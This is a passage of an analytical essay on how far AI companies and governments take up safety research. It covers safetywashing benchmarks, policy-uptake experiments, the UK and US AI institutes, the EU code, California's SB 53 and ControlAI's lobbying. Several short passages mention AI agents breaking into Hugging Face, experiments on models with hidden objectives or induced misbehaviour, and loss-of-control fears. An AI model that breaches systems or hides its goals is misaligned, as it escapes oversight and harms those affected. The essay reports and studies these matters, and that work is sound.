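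Other requests would cost companies little money but require them to give up a lot of control. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that outside auditors need access to a model's internals and information about its training, as well as its answers. Anthropic's experiment with four teams supports this argument, because only the team without such access failed. Companies have granted some of this access. For example, OpenAI let the evaluation group METR read GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in 2025. But the company decides whether to grant access, and it can also decide how long the tests last and which version the testers see.

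We should be careful about comparing these failures with the successes. A demand for a third of the budget is partly a bargaining position, and its supporters may be pleased if companies move from 3% to 6%. Failures are also less well documented, because companies announce the safeguards they adopt, while a researcher whose proposal was ignored may never learn whether anyone at the company read it.

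### Do companies adopt only what improves the product?

A sceptic could say that companies take up safety research when it makes their models more useful and leave the rest. The best-known evidence for this is *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). They combined the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then calculated how strongly scores on each of a set of safety benchmarks correlated with that measure.

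Ren and colleagues found that scores on several safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A company could raise its scores on both just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. More capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures how ruthlessly a model plays text-based games, and on WMDP, where a model is safer if it knows less about weapons. The correlation for WMDP was about −0.9. The researchers recommended that safety work concentrate on properties that don't improve with general capability.

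The study examines what benchmarks measure and does not trace any company's decision to adopt safety research. A correlation across models doesn't explain why two scores rise together. The richest developers train the most capable models and can also spend the most on making them truthful, so some of the improvement in truthfulness may come from safety work. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

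Companies have adopted some safety research that doesn't make their products more useful, so the sceptic's claim that they adopt only research that improves their products is false in its simple form. Some of this research addresses problems that get worse as models improve. More capable models know more about weapons, and Anthropic adopted classifiers to guard against this, which initially increased the computation needed to answer by almost a quarter. OpenAI's 2026 evidence suggests that reasoning also becomes harder to read as models improve, and several companies at least have a rule to protect its readability. Companies also test for dangerous abilities, which doesn't make a model more useful either.

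Human feedback improved the product most, and it spread fastest and furthest. The other adopted measures added some delay or computing cost, which companies then worked to reduce, as Shlegeris's model of pressure and inconvenience would predict. When Astra brought a large performance gain along with less readable reasoning, OpenAI accepted the less readable reasoning to get the gain. Companies will evidently accept some delay or expense for safety that customers don't want, but in none of these cases did a company make a sacrifice as large as losing its lead.

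This record is also less encouraging for outside researchers, because company staff produced most of the work that companies used, including the classifiers and the interpretability audits. Many company staff signed the paper on readable reasoning. Staff knew which code would have to change and could often change it themselves. A university group with an equally good idea would first have to find somebody inside the company who wanted it.

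## Do governments act on safety research?

Governments are the other main target of safety research, and researchers know more about how they use evidence than about how AI companies do. A country can have thousands of mayors or legislators, so researchers can give findings to some of them at random and see whether they act differently from the rest. There are too few frontier developers to run that experiment on them. The existing experiments are mostly about ordinary matters such as tax letters, but they help to separate two explanations for inaction. The first is indifference, which means officials wouldn't give up much to solve the problem even if someone handed them the solution. The second is what economists call inertia, which means officials want the problem solved but their organisation carries on as before, because a change needs staff, money or a decision that nobody has made.

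### Telling mayors about a tax letter

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's confederation of municipalities, which held a convention for incoming mayors in late 2016. They chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute presentation on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, including the results of several trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters.

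Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Attending raised the probability that a municipality used the letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about zero and 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, 100 invitations led to only about four more municipalities using the letters.

Still, the result is evidence that these politicians cared what works. The mayors who came gave up time they could have spent networking, and mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to come as those who could. In a separate experiment, 764 officials could give up tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, to learn the results of a study of early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

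The officials also paid some attention to the quality of the evidence, though less than they should have. Under standard assumptions, an ideal reasoner would weigh a study's result against their own earlier belief in a ratio proportional to the study's size. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high for it. About a quarter of the officials did not change their minds at all.

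Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they are cheap, easy and politically harmless. They also bring in money that mayors want. Mayors therefore need almost no motivation to adopt them, and one who does so after a 45-minute talk might still be unwilling to confront a powerful industry, even after a much longer talk.

### Cities that dropped their own successful trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied governments that had helped to produce the evidence themselves, unlike the Brazilian mayors, who heard about other people's research. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. In a typical trial, some people with an unpaid traffic fine got the usual letter and others got a simpler one. The researchers later asked every department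 involved whether it was using the new version, and in 27% of cases it was.

| Feature of the trial | Share of cities that adopted the result |
|---|---|
| New version did better, statistically significant | 30% |
| New version did better, not significant | 25% |
| New version did worse | 25% |
| City employee who ran the trial still worked there | 33% |
| That employee had left | 19% |
| City already sent a letter of this kind | 67% (14 of 21) |
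| Trial introduced a new letter | 12% (6 of 52) |

How well a letter worked made little difference to whether the city kept it. Cities were somewhat more likely to adopt the versions with the largest effects (38%, against 17% for the smallest), but with so few trials this could be chance. Whether the city already sent a letter of that kind mattered most. Cities that did only had to change the wording, while the others had to set up a new mailing, and most of those sent nothing after the trial ended. The gap in adoption between the two kinds of trial was 55 percentage points, while academics and the team's own staff had expected 11.

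The gap is strong evidence of inertia, because it was just as large between departments of the same city. If the city's leaders were simply indifferent, they would be expected to have dropped both kinds of letter. The price of paper doesn't explain the gap either, since the pattern was similar for emails and other online messages.

But inertia and low motivation partly overlap. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would have most helped them adopt successful results, a common answer was for decision-makers to make it a priority, while stronger evidence ranked near the bottom. A city that will edit a letter but won't organise a new mailing has some motivation to collect its fines, but not enough to do the extra work. This suggests that a government is much more likely to use an AI safety finding if some office already has a test, form or legal duty that the finding can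 improve.

### Who brings the information

Legislators have to notice an issue before they can act on it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Some emails told a story, such as one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers then counted who clicked on a link or signed up for an online seminar.

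Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases in an act that takes very little effort, so they are weak evidence of what legislators would do for AI policy, though they do count against total indifference. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. Low engagement from a legislature that meets for a month a year may therefore reflect a lack of time rather than indifference. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws also engaged much more, which may mean that they were keen to learn about an issue they had not yet dealt with.

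Who supplies the expertise also matters. Zelizer's *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in which three lobbyists gave policy expertise to legislators in two American states, with no sign that it changed the legislators' positions. The same expertise did change their positions when it came from a legislative staffer, probably because legislators are wary of information from people who want something. If this holds for AI, a researcher employed by a government may have more influence than an outside researcher with the same findings.

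### The British and American institutes

The British and American governments have hired AI safety researchers on a large scale. In November 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one the same week. Both institutes were meant to test advanced models, but neither could stop a company from releasing one.

Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. Kyle did not dismiss the danger that safety researchers worry about most, though some readers took the change as a retreat. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) quotes him as telling that month's Munich Security Conference that losing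 control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic." Later that year the institute helped launch a £15 million fund for alignment research, and it still studies whether people can monitor advanced models.

The American institute's mission narrowed more. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025. A month later, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) could not say whether the institute would survive. It survived, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with people who he said had used security as an excuse for regulation.

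CAISI gained access to more models in May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the tests would focus on "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements, or what it would do if a model did badly.

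A government that was openly hostile to the language of AI safety kept and expanded the testing programme. The new name made it easier for officials to support the work, and some of the tests safety researchers had developed fitted the new mission with little change. Research on bias and on dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate fitted it badly. The institutes are good evidence that governments will pay to learn about some risks, but because neither institute can block a release, they aren't evidence of what a government would give up once it had learned about those risks.

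### From expert reports to rules

Governments have also commissioned research. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, they agreed to back a scientific review of the dangers of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition of the review, called the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025. Its 96 expert contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By design, the report made no policy recommendations.

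A review like this is more likely to change how officials understand AI than to settle a particular decision. In his Munich speech, for example, Kyle cited the report when he warned that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But Britain's government, which had come to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, accepted the report's account of the danger and still did not introduce them. The report also did not set the agenda of the next summit, held in Paris a few weeks after its publication, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not about its safety.

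The European Union went further, imposing legal duties on developers of general-purpose models through its AI Act. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which the EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to write. Bengio chaired the group working on technical ways to reduce the most serious risks. Under the final code, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models are expected to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They are also expected to evaluate their models, in many cases with outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

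This is a clear case of uptake, because safety researchers had worked on loss of control for years before a regulator asked companies to assess it. But legislators had already passed the Act, with a deadline for the code, so the researchers did not have to persuade the EU to regulate. The EU only needed someone to write the code, just as the American cities that already sent a letter only needed the wording.

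California also gave researchers a chance to influence policy. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it was not based on enough evidence and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended more disclosure of developers' safety practices, legal protection for whistleblowers, a system for collecting incident reports, and access for outsiders to assess the risks. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

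California's SB 53 is probably the clearest example of safety research turning into American law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law drew on The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom requested from experts he chose after vetoing a stronger bill. The report was therefore partly advice on how to do something he was already willing to do. Legislators followed its case for disclosure more fully than its case for outside checks, which would have required more of companies, and they dropped a requirement for independent audits from an earlier version of SB 53.

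### What ControlAI learned from briefing lawmakers

Few lawmakers ask for a report on AI, so ControlAI has gone to see them one by one. The non-profit wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser there, began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, when she had no contacts in Parliament. She asked them to support a statement that refers to the "risk of extinction from AI" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

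By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 of them. She estimated that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and she considered this lack of capacity the main obstacle. One MP assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Such officials haven't yet considered the question and have nobody to do it for them, so they aren't exactly indifferent.

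García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers she briefed agreed to support the campaign's statement, although parliamentary staff had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. She also learned to suggest a specific action, after one lawmaker complained that he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do."

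ControlAI states in its *2025 Impact report* that it has briefed over 200 parliamentarians and has a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. The 200 include lawmakers in other countries, so the second figure isn't a share of the first. According to Andrea (2026), who testified to the Canadian Parliament for the group, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs now go on to support the campaign. The group also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada.

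These figures come from the campaign itself, which had no comparison group of similar lawmakers it did not brief. A lawmaker who accepts a meeting about extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores the email. The rise from a third to a half could mean the briefings improved, but supporters may also have introduced colleagues who already agreed with them. AI was also in the news far more by 2026, and García Martínez herself mentions sexualised deepfakes and the pace of AI development as reasons lawmakers became more interested.

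lgonza (2026) tried to fill part of this gap by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. By May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 of them in the Commons or Lords and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It had recruited them in 16 months with about three staff working on Parliament, at a rate of around 94 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar approach, managed about 45 a year. The comparison comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they openly disclose, and it measures how quickly campaigns collect names. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the eight, led to the Climate Change Act within three and a half years of its launch, and ControlAI has no comparable result yet.

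In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Supporting a statement is a weak test of motivation, because a backbench MP or peer gives up little by doing so, except perhaps some reputation. Voting for the shutdown power against the government's wishes would have been a stronger test, but by early May the Commons had not considered the amendment.

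Ministers also hear far more often from the AI industry. lgonza counted more than 530 meetings between British ministers and the industry about AI policy over roughly the same period. In the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

### Hacking gets Washington's attention

In 2026, one particular kind of risk changed priorities in the United States faster than years of general warnings had. In April, Anthropic announced that only selected customers could use its latest model, Mythos, because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. About a week later, members of a House subcommittee discussed AI with executives and academics. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) records that Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".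 Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he didn't trust Congress to put sensible safeguards in place. Robert Atkinson, who runs a pro-technology think tank, told them he did not expect AI to kill anyone in the room, but even he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

In early May, Axios reported that the White House was considering pre-clearance, under which a developer would need approval before releasing a new model. The order Trump issued around the beginning of June was about cybersecurity. According to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), it directed agencies to develop benchmarks of models' hacking abilities, which would determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

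In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of its hacking tests, days after both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Three months earlier, officials had considered a rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but companies can decline to take the tests they settled on. The administration was still doing more than it had been willing to do a year earlier, when it renamed its institute.

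Safety research probably did not cause this change. The order was in preparation before the Hugging Face attack, and it followed a company's announcement about its own product. But research affected what the government could do once it wanted to act. To decide which models are dangerous, officials need a way to measure hacking ability, and safety researchers had been developing such measurements for years. Nobody had an equally accepted test for whether a model would escape human control, and the government did not claim that its tests covered that.

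It was also easy for the government to care about hacking. Foreign spies and criminals attack American computers every day, several agencies already have the job of stopping them, and a model that helps attackers threatens the government itself. No agency is responsible for loss of control, and there are no recorded cases on the scale that worries researchers. The same officials can therefore care a lot about hacking but little about loss of control. An attack by AI agents acting without instructions involves both risks, which may be why it alarmed people who had paid little attention to loss of control.

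### Trump and Burnham

President Trump's statements that autumn are hard to reconcile. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

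These remarks fit a president who will accept measures against AI dangers as long as they do not slow American companies down relative to China. This explains the remarks better than a moderate position would. Voluntary tests and a task force led by an intelligence chief meet this condition. A mandatory delay for American developers would not, unless China accepted one too. On this reading, the government has some motivation to reduce the risk, but only until a rival might gain, which is roughly where the frontier developers' own promises stop too.

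Schiff observes in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early American AI policy had seemed bipartisan, and some of the alarm in Congress in 2026 was too. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called OpenAI's conduct before and during the Hugging Face attack "reckless". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was reportedly planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, though it was still far from becoming law.

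In a speech on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, a fear that safety researchers had discussed for decades. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

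This was a far stronger statement about loss of control than any of Trump's, but it did not bring a British law any closer. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, and Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wanted international principles first. That order is defensible, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese and a British law might do little except drive away investment. But it also means Britain gives up nothing until other countries agree. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, before the speech, but so much else had happened by November that nobody can say how much the campaign contributed.

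### Is asking for more evidence a way to delay?

Officials who decline to regulate AI often say they need more evidence first. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that being scared was not enough to write a law: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, his Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous.

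Lieu's question is reasonable, but Casper and colleagues point out that industries have used the same question to put off regulation for decades. They ask readers to guess the origins of three quotations that are hard to tell apart. These come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047, and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change. The exercise works as a warning, but it can't show that anyone in the AI debate is insincere, because an honest sceptic and a tobacco lobbyist would both say that the evidence is weak.

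Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, which argued that policies involving a large commitment should rest on a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice-president at Meta, had ties to companies that AI rules could affect, and the article did not disclose these ties. Casper and colleagues consider the article's proposed milestones too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. If so, a politician could wait for them indefinitely before acting.

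They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. Their main argument is that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because process rules provide the missing information. Without process rules, that information may never arrive, since companies have an incentive not to look for dangers or to record them in documents that a lawyer could later use against them in court.

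They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents, paying for outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, which was setting up a government institute. Both countries were paying researchers to look for evidence but letting developers decide how much of it the researchers could see.

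By mid-2025 the two sides were closer than their argument suggests. The California report, which Bommasani helped to lead, made many of the same recommendations as Casper and colleagues. It also accepted evidence such as modelling, simulations and the experience of other industries, not only harms that have already happened. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a government needs before it blocks a model's release or stops a training run.

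A track record can't settle that question for catastrophes. Suppose a rule would cost society $10 billion a year, and the disaster it guards against would cost $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by one in a thousand. But we would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to rule out a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk with 95% confidence by observation alone. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises for any very rare and very expensive harm. Officials have to rely on experiments, near misses and theory, or wait for the disaster. But a speculative argument can justify almost any rule if the imagined disaster is large enough, which is the best reason for officials to ask for more than speculation.

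One test of whether people sincerely want evidence is how they respond to a rule that would provide it. Newsom does fairly well, since he vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, commissioned a report and then signed a disclosure law based on it. Andreessen Horowitz does worse. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued in 2024 that governments should not go beyond existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of older technology. The firm then helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, whose New York law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The firm may have objected mainly to different rules in every state, but that explanation is less convincing because it did not campaign as hard for a federal disclosure law.

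After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley demanded evidence without using that demand as a reason to wait. He sent OpenAI 16 questions about what had happened and gave it until 1 October to answer. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August. A month later, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the science policy group Federation of American Scientists, argued that the public should not have to take claims about AI on faith when they could be verified. As long as the tests stay secret, members of Congress who ask about the threat have to take the word of the White House or the company.

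## Does the research agenda match what companies and governments want?

The US government could use researchers' tests of AI models' hacking ability because several agencies already worked on hacking. If target organisations mostly use research that fits their existing work, researchers could choose topics those organisations want studied. But a company may do that research without outside help and leave other problems unstudied. Researchers need to know what companies and governments already study or ask for before they can decide whether to meet that demand or work on neglected problems.

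### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the published research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 about safety or reliability. A model then sorted these into eight categories. If several institutions wrote a paper together, each got credit for its share of the authors.

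The companies' safety work increasingly focused on alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release. They studied the harms of models already in use less over time, and universities did almost all the research on ethics and bias. The companies' choice of topics also strongly influenced other researchers. The companies published less than half as many generative AI papers as the universities (1,527 against 3,578), but their papers received about 120,000 citations, against 79,000 for the universities' papers.

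Strauss and colleagues also searched the generative AI papers for words associated with risky uses, such as medicine, finance and persuasion. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives more mixed results.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
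|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (false statements, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Influence on users (persuasion, flattery, addiction) | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, perhaps because customers complain when a chatbot invents facts. They wrote about misinformation only a third as often as universities did. Both differences are roughly what we would expect if commercial interests shaped companies' choices. But universities wrote just as little as companies about persuasion and addiction, even though they have no chatbot business to protect.

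Lack of access could explain this. A researcher studying whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it would ideally follow their conversations for months, but only the company has the records. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies with the best data have the least incentive to publish what it shows about harm. Even Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people using the company's own app but not businesses that built its models into their products. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outsiders protected access to such data, and want the companies that do so to have legal protection.

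Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect partly on commercial incentives and partly on "x-risk" ideology, their term for the belief that unlikely but catastrophic outcomes matter most. If the second explanation is right, companies focus on alignment partly because they hired people who feared losing control of AI, and those people would regard that focus as a success. Strauss and colleagues see a gap because they give more weight to harms that are already happening.

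The figures omit some relevant research and disclosures. A keyword search misses a paper on persuasion if its title and abstract use other words. The study excludes system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, which contain much of what companies disclose about testing and misuse. It also misses the full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Like *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, the study covers only what companies chose to publish. Publication fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, so some of the apparent change in priorities may be a change in what companies were willing to share.

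### Three areas companies had little reason to study

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked which safety problems companies would probably leave to others. They found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about interpretability, together nearly two thirds of the total.

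Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered companies' incentives to do each kind of research, which might improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation, or make their products more useful. They left out the values of leaders and staff, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. This makes their forecast a useful test, because if a company pursued an area that these incentives discouraged, either its values mattered or the analysis missed an incentive.

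They expected three areas to stay neglected. One was model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. One of the 80 papers was on this topic. Such work could alarm the public, strengthen the case for regulation, and make the company that does it easier to sue.

Companies did more of this research than the incentives suggested they would. In 2025 Anthropic ran the experiment in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and OpenAI trained models on wrong answers in one subject to study how this made them misbehave in others. Delaney and colleagues had said Anthropic might continue, since its researchers pioneered the method. The research is some evidence that the people running these companies care about more than the three incentives, but the experiments are small and don't delay a product. They may also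 benefit the companies in a way that the analysis undervalued. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to prevent it, a strategy that publishing frightening experiments fits well.

Another neglected area was multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when AI systems interact. None of the 80 papers was mainly about it, although Google DeepMind had done related work that fell outside the search. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would want their agents to cooperate, because customers would pay for that. But when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no company has much reason to prevent such accidents.

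In 2026 Google DeepMind, two other funders and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit, offered $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is for work on agents that belong to different owners, although most groups of agents today have a single owner. Grants are up to $1 million, so the fund would pay for ten projects at the maximum size. The funders expect market forces to solve some of the problems but not all. Delaney and colleagues had expected the subject to become more relevant to companies as they built more agents. The gap between this research and what companies want has narrowed, although it took a joint fund.

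The last area was safety by design, which means finding ways to build AI that is safer from the start than today's trained networks, for example by proving mathematically that the risk stays below some limit. To adopt this approach, a company would have to move away from methods that work and sell well, and its first safe systems might be less capable.

In this area, a government funded research and then partly withdrew. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, and planned to give £18 million of it to one non-profit for the machine learning work. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had changed the plan because frontier models had repeatedly exceeded expectations and the programme's director thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough. ARIA has since put more into the programme's underlying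 tools and moved its practical applications towards cybersecurity. It kept the mathematical approach but dropped the plan for a dedicated organisation to develop the machine learning. The forecast has held up in this area despite the public funding.

The paper counts behind the forecast are small: two for safety by design, one for model organisms and none for multi-agent safety. The researchers assigned each paper to a single category, and corrected an early version because a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the mapping on the forum LessWrong, where Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, checked the data for the field he knew and found it noisy. Another commenter in the *IAPS* discussion thought that research outside the companies had probably done more for safety in total, which cannot be tested by counting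 company papers alone.

### What governments ask for

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chooses problems that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that a government is well placed to work on. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: hacking, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. Companies already publish a good deal on the risks in some of these areas, but Strauss and colleagues credited the five companies with only six papers in more than five years on AI's influence on people.

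The American government's requests are narrower. In June 2026 the defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the AI testing centre CAISI invited universities to work on 15 problems in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), private industry underfunds these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". The three agencies drew up the list after a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

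Companies do research these subjects, so the claim that industry neglects them is only partly right. In the IAPS mapping, 29 of the 80 company papers were on interpretability or robustness, which includes resistance to attack. But companies have less reason to study some of DARPA's questions. For example, some failures appear only after a long series of interactions, and DARPA wants to trace them without seeing inside the model. A government often can't look inside a model it buys, though the developer can. DARPA also wants to stop agents from carrying secrets between classification levels, which matters little to most customers.

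Multi-agent systems are on the American list too. A year earlier, after the White House proposed the programme, Joe O'Brien of IAPS asked for it to cover subjects that industry neglects, including interactions between agents. Nobody has shown that his request led to their inclusion.

A government may also want research that makes AI safer to use in ways that some safety researchers oppose. The American programme is meant for systems used in life-or-death military situations. DARPA holds that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make these systems secure. A researcher who thinks armed forces shouldn't deploy them could do exactly what DARPA asks and still regret the result.

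*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader, internationally agreed set of priorities. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of several frontier developers, helped to prepare them. The priorities include work on hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, models that anyone can download and modify, chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and trials of AI's effects on mental health. The last two concern the kinds of harm from AI use that Strauss and colleagues found companies neglecting.

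Bengio and colleagues argue that sharing such research often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". That makes agreement easier, but it also makes it weak evidence that companies and governments care about the problems.

Among AI safety topics, bias research attracts interest from the fewest powerful organisations. Companies publish little of it, the British institute has said it will not focus on it, and the American list does not include it. A researcher who worked only on what these organisations want would drop the subject, even though biased hiring systems would still harm the people they reject. Courts, other regulators and employers may want the research, so the institutes' requests should not be treated as a full account of what governments want.

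### The argument over following demand

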